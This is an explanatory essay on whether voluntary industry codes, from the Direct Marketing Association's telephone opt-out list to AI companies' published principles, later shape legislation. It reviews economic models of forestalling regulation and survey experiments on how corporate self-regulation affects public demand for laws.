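# Do early industry-written principles during technological disruptions end up shaping later law?

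## What counts as industry-written principles shaping the law

Industry-written principles are published texts in which firms or their trade bodies commit to conduct that no law requires. They tend to appear when existing rules don't adequately cover a new technology. American direct marketers adopted such principles for telephone selling in the 1980s, website owners for personal data in the 1990s, and AI companies for their own products from the late 2010s. Legislators usually take up the issue later. Some write the principles into law, some ignore them, and some decide they are sufficient and pass no law.

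Lawyers class these texts as soft law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses that term for instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, private standards, best practices and certification programmes. His examples include the seven AI principles that Google announced in 2018 and a set from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body. Both count as industry-written principles here, as does a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. Self-regulation requires an industry to apply and police its rules as well as publish them.

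Much soft law comes from outside industry. Scientists wrote the genetic engineering guidelines that came out of the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 2018 the UK House of Lords recommended a cross-sector AI code and added, in a passage Marchant quotes, that the code could in time provide the basis for statutory regulation. If Parliament ever based a statute on it, soft law would have become hard law, but that would be little evidence of industry's influence. The distinction also matters when counting soft-law programmes. *Soft law 2.0*, a survey from Arizona State University, found 634 such programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, and governments had initiated about a third of them.

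The same survey lists 158 sets of principles and 60 standards as separate types, and the two are worth keeping apart. A technical standard specifies how equipment works. For example, the telephone industry developed the STIR/SHAKEN framework so that networks can verify a caller's number. Under a law against illegal automated calls that Congress passed at the end of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required providers to install the framework in their internet-based networks by June 2021, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025). A regulator who wants networks to work together has good reason to adopt a standard that engineers have already built. That reason doesn't apply to a promise about how a firm will treat people, so the success of standards is poor evidence about whether principles will shape law.

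Lobbying for a bill means telling legislators what the law should contain, so it is also different from publishing a code, in which a firm tells customers and the public what it will do in the meantime. Trade bodies often do both, because they can point to their code when they argue against a statute.

### What can become of a voluntary text

Codification happens when a statute or binding regulation adopts the wording, the central mechanism or the procedure of an earlier voluntary text. Shared wording is the easiest form to spot. Lawmakers can also adopt a mechanism, such as a list that people join to stop sales calls, without copying the text's wording.

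Lawmakers can also leave the code private and attach legal consequences to it. The usual tool is a safe harbour, which treats a firm as compliant, or shields it from liability, if it follows stated steps or an approved code. *The Law and Policy of Online Privacy* describes a related arrangement under the European Union's 1995 data protection directive, in which a member state passes a comprehensive statute and then invites in representatives of the regulated sectors. Enforced self-regulation gives firms less choice, because the law requires each of them to write its own rules and penalises it for breaking them.

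A promise can acquire legal force without a new statute. Many countries prohibit deceptive business practices, and a firm that publishes a commitment and breaks it may have deceived its customers. Marchant lists this among the indirect ways to enforce soft law. It applies only to firms that made the promise, and a cautious firm can promise less. Regulators may also be unable to keep up. The US Department of Commerce raised the idea that industries would write privacy codes and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would enforce them. In *Can Privacy Self-Regulation Work for Consumers?*, Hoofnagle (2011) called the assumption that the FTC could police such promises problematic.

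Forestalling occurs when voluntary action prevents, delays or weakens a law that would otherwise have passed. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to avoid government interference in their sector. This describes the publishers' motive, but showing that the ratings worked as intended would also require evidence that a law would otherwise have passed.

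Bypassing covers the remaining possibility: lawmakers proceed without regard to the voluntary text, or look at it and reject its approach.

Any of these outcomes can lead to entrenchment, where rules protect the market position of the firms that wrote them by raising rivals' costs or fixing a favourable standard. A codified rule may suit equipment that the large firms already own. A code that prevented a statute may also favour those firms if customers or insurers start to demand compliance with it. Showing entrenchment therefore requires separate evidence about competition, whatever happened to the text.

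### The counterfactual problem

When a legislature passes a law that closely resembles an earlier trade body's code, it may have copied the code, or both may have drawn on an older source. Shared sources are common in privacy, where many texts descend from the Fair Information Practices, a widely accepted list of duties for anyone who handles personal data. *Privacy Self Regulation* (Hoofnagle, 2005) sets out eight of these duties, including security, limits on collection and the individual's right of access. If a privacy code and a later statute both promise access, both may have taken it from the Fair Information Practices.

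Another reason sequence alone proves little is that firms have motives to write rules early, including the hope of heading off stricter ones. Codes will therefore cluster where a law was already likely, and they will precede the law even if they had no influence on it.

It is even harder to show that industry principles forestalled a law, because there is no law to explain. The best available substitute is usually a bill that was advancing and then stopped, with some record of why.

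Four kinds of evidence can help show whether an industry code shaped a later law. Shared wording is strong evidence when the phrase is so unusual that two drafters would be unlikely to choose it independently. Legislative history, meaning committee reports, hearings and the explanations that agencies publish with their rules, can show whether lawmakers knew of the code and what they thought of it. It also helps to know who drafted the legal text and whether the people who wrote the code supported the result. Timing is the weakest evidence of influence, but it can rule influence out if the law came before the code.

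### A worked example: the telephone opt-out list

The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), a US trade body, set up its Telephone Preference Service in 1985. Consumers who wanted no sales calls had to write to the DMA, which put their names on a national list and required its members to respect it. The FTC described the service's terms in a 2002 proposal in the Federal Register. The DMA did not advertise the service and could punish a member who ignored the list only by expelling it. Companies outside the association could buy the list but did not have to use it.

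The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allowed the FCC to create a government version, a single national database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of the Telemarketing Industry*. The FCC considered the idea but rejected it. Its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1992) cited a first-year cost of at least $20 million, the difficulty of keeping the entries accurate, and the risk to people with unlisted numbers. The FCC instead required each company to keep a list of people who had asked it to stop calling, so anyone who wanted no telemarketing calls had to repeat the request to every company that called.

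The DMA's list already existed, and a national public list did not follow for another decade, but there is little evidence that the DMA's list caused the delay. The FCC held up the company list as the effective alternative, and its objections to a national database would have applied whether or not a trade association offered its own service.

The states acted next, and they took different approaches. Florida created the first state do-not-call list in 1987, and 27 states had passed do-not-call laws by August 2002. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Ring in Do Not Call Laws* (2001), Maine, Connecticut and Wyoming required telemarketers to use the DMA's own list, at a time when the DMA was leading the opposition to do-not-call laws. This was a very direct form of codification, because the voluntary list itself became the legal one. A failed bill in Congress would have done something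 similar nationwide by making all telemarketers check their calling files against the DMA's list and the state lists.

By the time the FTC proposed a national registry in January 2002, the DMA's service had become the industry's main argument against one. Industry commenters told the agency that the service already amounted to a national registry, and that it covered banks, telephone carriers and charities, which lay outside the FTC's jurisdiction. In its *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003), the FTC applauded the DMA's effort but named two serious shortcomings: the system was voluntary, and the DMA could sanction only its own members, who numbered about 5,000. Consumers on the DMA's list told the agency that they received fewer unwanted calls but were still getting some. Of roughly 64,000 comments, about 44,000 supported a national registry and about 15,000 opposed it.

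The registry opened in June 2003, and the FCC (2003) published its own national do-not-call rules that July. The two systems compare as follows.

| | Telephone Preference Service | National Do Not Call Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1985 | 2003 |
| Operator | Direct Marketing Association | Federal Trade Commission |
| Who must obey | DMA members | Telemarketers generally, with exemptions |
| Penalty | Expulsion from the association | Civil penalties |
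| How to join | Free by letter, online for a fee | Free by telephone, internet or post |
| Enrolment | Under 5 million at its peak | 51,968,777 by 30 September 2003; 258,515,050 by 30 September 2025 |

The peak figure for the DMA comes from Hoofnagle, who wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and took the contrast as proof that self-regulation had failed. He reports that Americans enrolled 10 million numbers on the registry's first day, but the FTC says the first 10 million took four days. The comparison also overstates the gap somewhat, because one person can register several numbers, as noted in the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Even so, the public list gathered more than ten times the DMA's peak enrolment in about three months. Publicity and ease of joining probably explain much of the difference, and a trade association could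 have supplied both if it had wanted a long list.

The federal government kept the idea of a central list that people join to stop sales calls, but changed who ran it and what it covered, and made compliance mandatory. Some privacy groups had urged the FTC to ban sales calls to everyone except people who had agreed to them in advance. If the FTC had agreed, it would have rejected the central idea of the DMA's service, and the case would count as bypassing.

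The evidence is mixed on whether the government got the do-not-call list from the DMA. The DMA's list is two years older than Florida's, but the idea behind it is older than both. The proposal in the Federal Register recounts that in 1965 California's utilities commission considered and rejected a symbol in the telephone directory for people who did not want solicitations, and that a member of Congress introduced a Telephone Privacy Act in 1973. Comparing the wording doesn't help, because a list of telephone numbers has little wording to copy. The agency wrote the rule over the DMA's objections. Chief Marketer's *FTC Releases Proposals for National Do-Not-Call List* reported a statement by the association's president that the government "may be overstepping its boundaries".

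The regulatory history shows that the FTC knew the DMA's service well and also had the states in mind. In 1992 the company that ran Florida's list had offered to expand it into a national one, and once the federal registry opened, states handed their lists over. The FTC's *Do Not Call Registrations by Consumer State* (2005) credits Colorado with 2,303,659 registrations, including 1,050,062 that came from the state, and has no column for numbers from the DMA. The state lists seem to be the more direct source of the federal rule. The industry's code influenced that rule indirectly if Florida's legislators had the DMA's list in mind in 1987, and otherwise may not have influenced it at all. This case is best classified as codification of the device, though it is quite uncertain whether the industry's code led to the law.

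Industry did influence the final rule, though by lobbying. The FTC's first draft had no exemption for existing customers. After what the FTC called strong advocacy from industry, the final version let a company call anyone who had bought from it in the previous 18 months or made an inquiry in the previous three months. Nearly every state law already had such an exemption. The exemption plausibly favours a firm with a long customer list over a newcomer with none, which would make it a mild form of entrenchment. That is an inference from the terms of the rule, and nobody has measured the effect in this case.

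Industry lost on federal pre-emption, which would have made federal law displace the state laws. Many companies were willing to accept a federal registry on that condition. The economist James Miller testified that complying with the federal list alone would cost sellers $6.6 million in total, compared with about $100 million if they also had to buy every state's list. The states kept their laws. Three years later, a lawyer for the industry was still complaining about this in Olshan's *DMA TPS*, a note on the DMA's decision to stop taking new names for its list from 1 November 2006. The DMA made an exception for residents of Maine, Pennsylvania and Wyoming, where its list was still the official state registry. Connecticut, which had once required telemarketers to use the DMA's list, now keeps one that must by law be identical to the federal registry, according to the Connecticut General Assembly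 (2023).

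## Economic models of why firms write rules before governments do

No law required the DMA to start its no-call list. Economists usually explain such voluntary rules as a response to laws that firms expect. A firm may accept a cost now because it hopes to avoid a law or weaken one that is already on its way. It may also want a law that will hurt its competitors more than itself. Each motive implies something different about what legislators do next. Most of the models are about pollution, and "abatement" below means reducing it.

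### Doing enough to avoid a law

The main model of forestalling is a three-stage game from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper later published in a journal (2000).

Firms begin by choosing an amount of voluntary abatement, Z_V, which may be zero. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, each pays a fixed organising cost, f, for learning about the issue and agreeing on a strategy, and then spends m on lobbying. Firms lobby against them. Total lobbying by consumers, M, and by firms, L, determines mandatory abatement, Z_M(M,L), which rises with M and falls with L. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Their costs depend on total abatement, Z_V + Z_M, and consumers bear part of those costs through higher prices.

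If U(Z) is a consumer's utility when total abatement is Z, consumers stay out of politics when

U(Z_V) ≥ U(Z_V + Z_M) − m − f

Consumers incur the costs m and f only if they lobby for a law. Firms can therefore offer less abatement than a law would require and still leave consumers as well off as if they had lobbied. Firms will make the offer if it costs them less than complying with the law and lobbying against it.

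This example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. If firms make no voluntary cuts, consumers can win a law that cuts pollution by 6 units. Consumers value the cut at 84 and spend 20 on lobbying, which leaves 64 before organising costs. Firms spend 36 to obey the law and 13 lobbying against it, for a total of 49. The table shows how voluntary cuts change the consumers' choice.

| Voluntary cut (units) | Value to consumers if they accept it | Value if they fight for more, after lobbying | Organising cost that just keeps them out | Cost to firms if consumers accept |
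|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 84 | 20 | 16 |
| 7 | 91 | 94 | 3 | 49 |

Suppose that organising costs consumers 20, and that they accept an offer from firms to cut pollution by 4 units. The firms pay 16 instead of 49, and consumers get 64. If the firms had done nothing and consumers had fought them, consumers would have had 84 − 20 − 20 = 44 left after paying to organise and lobby. Both sides gain even though pollution falls by 4 units instead of 6. Their joint gain of 53 equals what they save on organising and lobbying.

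If organising costs more than 64, consumers stay out even if firms cut nothing, so firms don't. If it costs less than 3, firms would have to cut more than 7 units to keep consumers out. Fighting is cheaper, so they make no voluntary cut and the law passes. Between those limits, firms forestall the law, and the cut they need to make shrinks as organising gets more expensive. The lower limit doesn't always exist. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms can sometimes forestall a law even when organising is free, if lobbying is expensive enough.

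Oddly, consumers can therefore end up worse off when political organising costs them less. In the example, they get 91 when organising costs 3, because firms cut 7 units to keep them out of politics. When it costs 2, firms stop trying to keep them out, and consumers fight and end up with 62. Maxwell and colleagues use this reasoning to question government funding for consumer advocates.

In the model, firms also have a reason to act through a trade body. Each firm would like the others to pay for forestalling the law, so firms that act separately can forestall it over a narrower range of organising costs than firms that coordinate. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust law should let firms agree on voluntary abatement.

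In the model, consumers gain when voluntary abatement persuades them not to lobby, even if they could have won a law by lobbying. Consumers who already have some abatement care less about getting more, so they would lobby less. Firms would lobby harder, because each further unit costs them more than the last. The mandatory amount would fall, but by less than one unit for every voluntary unit, so lobbying would now end with more total abatement than if the firms had done nothing. Consumers would also spend less to get it. If they still prefer not to lobby, they must be better off than under the law they would otherwise have won.

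That proof assumes that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Maxwell and colleagues point out that theory gives no reason to expect such an effect in either direction, but they don't measure it. The proof also compares self-regulation with a law that comes out of a lobbying contest. In their model, such a law is weaker than the social optimum because consumers are numerous and each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Self-regulation can be even further from the optimum and still count as an improvement, because it saves political costs.

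Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, looks instead at obstacles inside the legislature. Some existing policies survive because no alternative can win enough votes, and political scientists call the range of such policies the gridlock interval. In Baron's model, a firm self-regulates just enough to reach the edge of that interval, where a new law can no longer pass. Pressure from activists can push the firm to go further.

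### The test on toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on data from a 1986 US law that made manufacturers report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The first figures, for 1987, became public in June 1989. The economists followed 17 chemicals that they describe as unregulated, state by state, from 1987 to 1992. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40%.

They couldn't observe the threat of regulation directly, so as a proxy they used the number of people per thousand residents who belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. Pollution may itself affect membership, for example if environmentalists move to cleaner states, so they first predicted each state's membership from its education level, voting record and other characteristics. They then used the predicted figure to explain the ratio of toxic releases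 to the value of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

One more member per thousand residents was associated with a fall of 0.018 in that ratio, or about 5% of its average of 0.357. The result is statistically significant at the 5% level. After controlling for membership and the other variables, the ratio also fell by about 0.033 a year across all states. This general decline was large compared with the differences that membership explains, and better technology could account for some of it.

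The method also assumes that education and voting affect releases only through membership and the other variables in the equation. That is doubtful, since better-educated states may have cleaner factories for unrelated reasons. Nobody collected the figures before 1987, so it's impossible to say whether publishing them started the decline. Firms may also have been responding to investors. Maxwell and colleagues cite Konar and Cohen (1997), who found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

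In February 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to cut the same 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It offered publicity and some technical help but set no penalties. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals in the inventory. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme signalled a greater threat of federal regulation, but the publicity may also have attracted firms. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the same programme and list deterring lobbying and securing tougher standards for rivals among the possible motives for taking part.

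The bigger limitation is that the test covers only half of the theory. It provides some evidence that firms do more when a law is more likely. It doesn't show the half that matters for forestalling, which is that states held back from legislating because firms had done more.

### Doing enough to weaken a law

Sometimes a legislature has ordered a standard but an agency is still deciding how strict to make it. Firms can no longer avoid the law, but they can try to influence its content. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, model this with two firms, one of which sells a better (for example, cleaner) product than the other.

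In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, an earlier working paper, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell find that a minimum standard in this setting makes both firms raise their quality, lower their prices and sell more, so total welfare rises. The firms have less reason to like the standard, because it makes their products more alike and so makes them compete harder on price. If the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the agency acts, the agency chooses a weaker standard and welfare falls. One likely reason is that the standard can no longer raise that firm's quality, so the agency has less to gain from being strict. Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays between a legislature's order and the finished rule, since they give the high-quality firm time to commit first.

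Lyon and Maxwell, who worked on both this model and the forestalling model, compare the two strategies in *Corporate environmental strategies as tools to influence regulation* (1999). They find that forestalling a law saves enough in political costs to outweigh any loss of environmental quality, whereas softening a law that is already coming raises profits by less than the environmental damage it causes. This makes sense because once the law is certain, there is no political fight left to avoid.

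The welfare loss also depends on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) finds that a mild minimum standard reduces welfare if firms compete by choosing quantities instead of prices. In such a market, a leading firm might do no harm by getting the standard weakened.

### Inviting a law that hurts rivals

Some firms want stricter laws. A rule that raises costs across an industry usually pushes up the market price, so a firm whose costs rise only a little can end up with higher profits. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman described the strategy in 1983 and mentioned regulation as one way to carry it out. However, a firm that wants such a law has to get it from a government that may care about the public as a whole.

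*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) shows how voluntary action can help. In the model, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a clean one that may cost more, and one of them, the leader, is better at using the clean one. Both firms know whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't. The government would require the clean technology if it were cheap, but thinks it is probably too expensive, so at first it doesn't require it.

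The leader would gain from the law whether or not the clean technology is cheap, so it has a reason to say the technology is cheap even if that's false. Adopting the technology before the law requires it is better evidence that compliance is affordable, because a leader that adopts alone gives up profit while its rival keeps its costs down, and it gives up more if the technology is expensive. If the government responds by regulating, the leader recovers its losses at the rival's expense.

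Denicolò gives a numerical example. Set each firm's profit at 100 when both use the dirty technology. His formulas then imply the following profits.

| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, adopting alone | 100 | 56 |
| Leader, after the law | 156 | 127 |
| Rival, after the law | 25 | 14 |

When the technology is cheap, the leader loses nothing by adopting early. When it is expensive, the leader gives up 44 at first to gain 27 later, so bluffing is worthwhile only if the leader gives the period after the law more than about 1.65 times the weight of the period before it. Above that threshold, a leader with high costs sometimes bluffs, so the government can't fully trust early adoption and sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good. In another equilibrium, the leader doesn't adopt early because the government would ignore it.

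In another of Denicolò's examples, the leader has no cost advantage, and its rival is a newcomer that can afford to enter only if it is allowed to use the dirty technology. The law entrenches the leader by keeping the newcomer out, and the leader prefers a monopoly with higher costs to competition with lower ones.

Denicolò gives two apparent examples. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its new standards on it, while the industry's trade association strongly opposed the standards. DuPont held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a class of industrial chemicals. In the mid-1980s it broke with an alliance of CFC producers and began lobbying for tighter controls. Both examples fit the theory, but Denicolò presumably chose them for that reason, and they don't show how common the strategy is.

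A firm with low compliance costs may also prefer to hide them. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argues that a firm which does a lot voluntarily reduces the risk of regulation but also reveals that it can comply cheaply. If a law passes anyway, the regulator may enforce it more strictly against that firm. Whether voluntary action helps or hurts the firm therefore depends largely on whether the regulator applies one rule to everyone or decides how much flexibility to give each firm.

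### Delay

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator interact over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the administrative costs of public regulation but also leads to delays. The regulator has a reason to wait if it thinks the firm might act on its own, and the firm may wait to see whether anyone forces it to act.

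In Egorov and Harstad's model, when the regulator is inactive, firms self-regulate to prevent or end boycotts, and the contest as a whole helps activists and harms firms. When the regulator is active, firms self-regulate to prevent public regulation, and the contest helps firms and harms activists. Egorov and Harstad consider these predictions consistent with there being more self-regulation and activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe.

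### Which assumptions drive the results

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about government. Maxwell and colleagues treat law as the product of a lobbying contest, so avoiding the contest saves money. Lutz and colleagues assume a regulator that tries to maximise welfare, so a firm that manipulates it will tend to reduce welfare. Denicolò also assumes a benevolent government, but one that lacks information, which a firm's voluntary action can supply. Anyone who thinks legislation is mostly a fight between interest groups should be less worried about forestalling than someone who thinks agencies usually get things right.

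The forestalling model assumes that firms are identical and that no newcomer can enter, which Maxwell and colleagues note is why none of the firms wants stricter rules. If one firm had lower costs, or a newcomer could enter, a firm might support stricter rules to raise its rivals' costs.

The models differ on whether a firm's commitment must be binding. In the forestalling model it must be. A firm might build abatement into its equipment or sell an environmental group the right to dictate its production methods. Maxwell and colleagues state that a non-binding action has no strategic effect. In the model of Lutz and colleagues, the leader also has to commit before the regulator sets the standard. In Denicolò's model, by contrast, the leader can return to the dirty technology if the government does nothing, because the profit it has already lost is enough to persuade the government. Making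 adoption irreversible makes the signal more expensive and less common, but firms still sometimes send it.

These models are difficult to apply to industry-written principles because a firm can usually rewrite its principles. Publishing them also costs little, so it resembles the announcement that the government in Denicolò's model would ignore. Taken strictly, the models imply that principles affect the law only when firms have spent money on following them or would find it costly to stop.

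The models assume, though, that voters and legislators understand what the firms have done. If either group believes an unenforced promise, firms can forestall a law much more cheaply, and the argument that consumers gain no longer holds. Survey experiments can test how people react to such promises.

### What each model predicts

| Model | What happens to the law | Who wants it | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
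| Maxwell and colleagues | It doesn't pass if firms do enough | Consumers; firms oppose it | Firms do more as the threat grows, but may stop once organising becomes very cheap |
| Lutz and colleagues | It passes with a weaker standard | The leading firm prefers it weak | The leading firm commits after the legislature's order and before the agency's rule |
| Denicolò | It becomes stricter after a firm acts voluntarily | The leading firm; rivals oppose it | The firm has given up profit, and rivals' costs rise more than its own |
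| Egorov and Harstad | It comes later | Activists, where the regulator is active | Self-regulation responds to boycotts where the regulator is inactive |

The order of events can't show which model is right. If a law follows voluntary action, the signalling model explains it directly, but under the forestalling model the firms may have tried to prevent the law and failed, or the law might have been stricter if they hadn't acted, as Denicolò acknowledges. Which firms supported the law is more useful evidence. The DMA's opposition to the federal registry fits failed forestalling much better than signalling. A leading firm's support for a law over its own trade association's objections, as in the Arco case, fits signalling better. Judging whether firms weakened a law also requires knowing how strict a version lawmakers had in mind before the firms acted.

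## Experiments on whether voluntary action reduces demand for regulation

Voluntary action can prevent a law only if people who would have pushed or voted for it lose interest. Survey experiments can test whether this happens. Researchers randomly assign people to read about one voluntary programme, a different one, or none. If support for a law then differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference.

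### Breadth and depth

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether firms can prevent strict legal rules by adopting modest voluntary ones. They surveyed activists, ordinary citizens and government officials, all of whom might demand environmental regulation. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists.

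Respondents said how much they supported strict regulation, read about voluntary action by firms, and then answered the same question again. The study covered six environmental issues. For one, the strict regulation was a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink.

The programmes varied in breadth and depth. Broad programmes included every firm, and narrow ones included half. Depth was how much the participating firms did. In the packaging example, a deep programme meant containers with 70% recycled content and a shallow one meant 30% (Malhotra 2019, in a summary for Stanford's business school).

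The researchers also simulated the political contest over regulation. The table shows how often supporters of regulation dominated, according to Malhotra. The middle column shows how much recycled plastic each programme would produce across the whole industry, assuming that all firms are the same size and that firms outside the programme use no recycled plastic.

| Programme | Recycled content across the industry (packaging example) | Cases in which supporters of regulation dominated |
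|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 68% |
| Broad and deep | 70% | 4% |
| Broad and shallow | 30% | 16% |
| Narrow and deep | 35% | Slightly below 68% |

The number of firms that joined a voluntary programme mattered more than how much it required of them. An undemanding programme greatly weakened the supporters of regulation if every firm joined, whereas a demanding one had little effect if only half did.

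The last two rows are the most surprising. Half the industry using 70% recycled plastic is slightly better for the environment than the whole industry using 30%, but it was much less effective at reducing demand for regulation. The recycling figures apply to only one of the six issues, so this comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that respondents, unlike consumers in the forestalling model, weren't just adding up the environmental benefit.

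Malhotra suggests that people may see a programme as a true substitute for public regulation only if the whole industry joins. This makes sense, because the main advantage of a law over a promise is that it binds firms that would rather not comply. If half the industry stays out, there is still a reason to pass a law, no matter how much the other half does. The FTC made a similar point when it complained that the DMA could discipline only its own members over its no-call list.

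Another, less interesting explanation is that people can easily tell that 100% of companies is a lot, but few know whether 30% recycled content is. The result also depends on the levels the researchers chose. A programme that promised 2% recycled content might have failed even if every firm had joined. And since they compared half the industry with all of it, the experiment can't show whether 90% would count as broad, which matters because a trade body rarely includes every firm.

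Asking people the same question twice may lead them to guess that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. But narrow programmes had little effect even though people answered twice there too, so repetition alone can't explain the much larger effect of broad programmes.

Malhotra and colleagues report that relatively modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict regulation among voters, activists and officials, and that the effects were strongest when every company joined. The effect on activists is especially important for forestalling regulation because they are most likely to organise a campaign.

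The simulations may make the shift in opinion look larger than it was, because even a moderate shift can change which side wins a fairly close contest. Any such simulation must also rely on assumptions about how opinion turns into political power, so the ranking of the programmes is more reliable than the percentages.

These results suggest that an industry trying to avoid a law does better with a weak promise that every firm will sign than with a demanding one that splits the industry. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", where greenwashing means a show of environmental concern with little behind it. He thinks this may make it more important for outside bodies to audit companies and publish their findings.

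### When corporate action raises support for a law

Voluntary action could also increase demand for regulation. If a large company changes its practices, people may conclude that there was a real problem and the law should deal with it. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) tested this in two studies against the rival view that people stop wanting a law when they see the private sector managing the problem. It found that announcements of new corporate practices can increase public support for legislation, but the effect varies with people's political orientation.

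The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the wider project, gives the example of McDonald's deciding to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Its customers might become more willing to support a ban on cages, or they might decide that a ban was no longer necessary. In another example, an energy company publicly accepts climate change and commits to cutting its emissions, which might make some customers more willing to believe that climate change is real. The company might be unusually persuasive because it would seem to have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

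These findings differ from those of Malhotra and colleagues, but the two teams asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice the company had already adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what firms were doing, such as a ban on plastic packaging when firms had only promised to use more recycled plastic. The same voluntary programme could make people less interested in a strict law, which would help forestall it, and more interested in a law that copies the programme, which would make codification more likely.

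Some evidence suggests that people give up on a drastic measure fairly easily when offered a milder one. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of US voters by a campaign group, found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when pollsters offered standards as an alternative. The poll doesn't test self-regulation, because those standards weren't a company's promise, but it suggests that some respondents who stopped supporting a packaging ban might still have supported a law requiring recycled content. An experiment could check this by asking the same people about both laws.

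The number of companies involved may also explain some of the difference. If only McDonald's switches to cage-free eggs, its competitors still use cages, and a law would make them stop. This fits the finding that narrow programmes barely reduce demand for regulation, but it doesn't explain why support would rise. For that, people would have to learn from the company's action that the problem is serious or that solving it is affordable. In Denicolò's model, a government learns about cost from a firm's behaviour, and voters could learn in the same way.

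Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite corporate endorsements when they explain a proposed law to the public. A company that publishes principles to avoid a law may therefore help the law's supporters argue for it. Because the effect depends on political orientation, this would work better with some electorates than others.

### Whether people believe the promise

Governments rarely regulate what their firms do abroad, although international institutions have issued non-binding codes. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, used a Swiss national referendum on how to regulate firms' conduct abroad for their study.

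In a nationally representative experiment with 1,564 people, about 60% initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

This is compatible with Malhotra's warning about greenwashing, because a promise can be shallow and still be credible. A firm that promises 30% recycled content and delivers it has kept its word, even though it has done little. Together, the Swiss and American results suggest that a modest promise can reduce demand for a law if people believe firms will keep it, and that an ambitious promise won't reduce demand much if people doubt it. Many industry-written principles have no enforcement mechanism, so a lack of credibility may weaken them as much as their content does.

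The Swiss proposal won slightly more than half the votes in November 2020, but failed because most cantons rejected it. With a vote that close, even a small change in opinion could have mattered. The experiment can't show whether real companies' initiatives caused such a change, because the researchers chose which initiatives respondents read about.

Exposing a hollow promise may not quickly bring back demand for regulation. In an experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, reported in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) found that accusing firms of greenwashing changed voters' attitudes but led to only modest changes in the policies they wanted. Kolcava concludes that short-run shifts in public support for regulation are unlikely to keep firms in check. However, an accusation in a survey is much milder than a real scandal, which may last for months and produce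 identifiable victims.

### From survey answers to laws

All of these experiments measure what people say about a law, usually within minutes of reading about a company or an industry. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, unlike supporting it in a survey, and in the forestalling model that expense is a large part of why firms can avoid a law cheaply. Someone whose support weakens a little might still vote for the law but stop donating to the campaign, so the surveys could understate the political effect of a voluntary programme. They could also overstate it, because survey respondents often hear only one side, while in a real dispute campaigners would point out the programme's flaws.

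The programmes were also simpler than real ones. Malhotra and colleagues told respondents exactly how many firms would take part and what they would do. In practice, people may not know that a code exists, let alone which companies have signed it, and firms can leave or change their promises. An experiment that ends after one survey can't show whether support for regulation recovers within a year, which matters because a bill may take several years to pass.

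Surveying officials brings the research closer to lawmaking, but an official answering a survey isn't under pressure from a party, a committee or a lobbyist. None of these experiments tracked whether a bill passed. They show that voluntary action can reduce demand for strict rules, which makes it more plausible that such action forestalls laws, but they can't show how often it has done so.

### Attitudes to self-regulation of AI

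Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on AI companies' promises. The closest is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

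Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They preferred governments to firms by only about 3 points, and that preference came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference about AI in the workplace.

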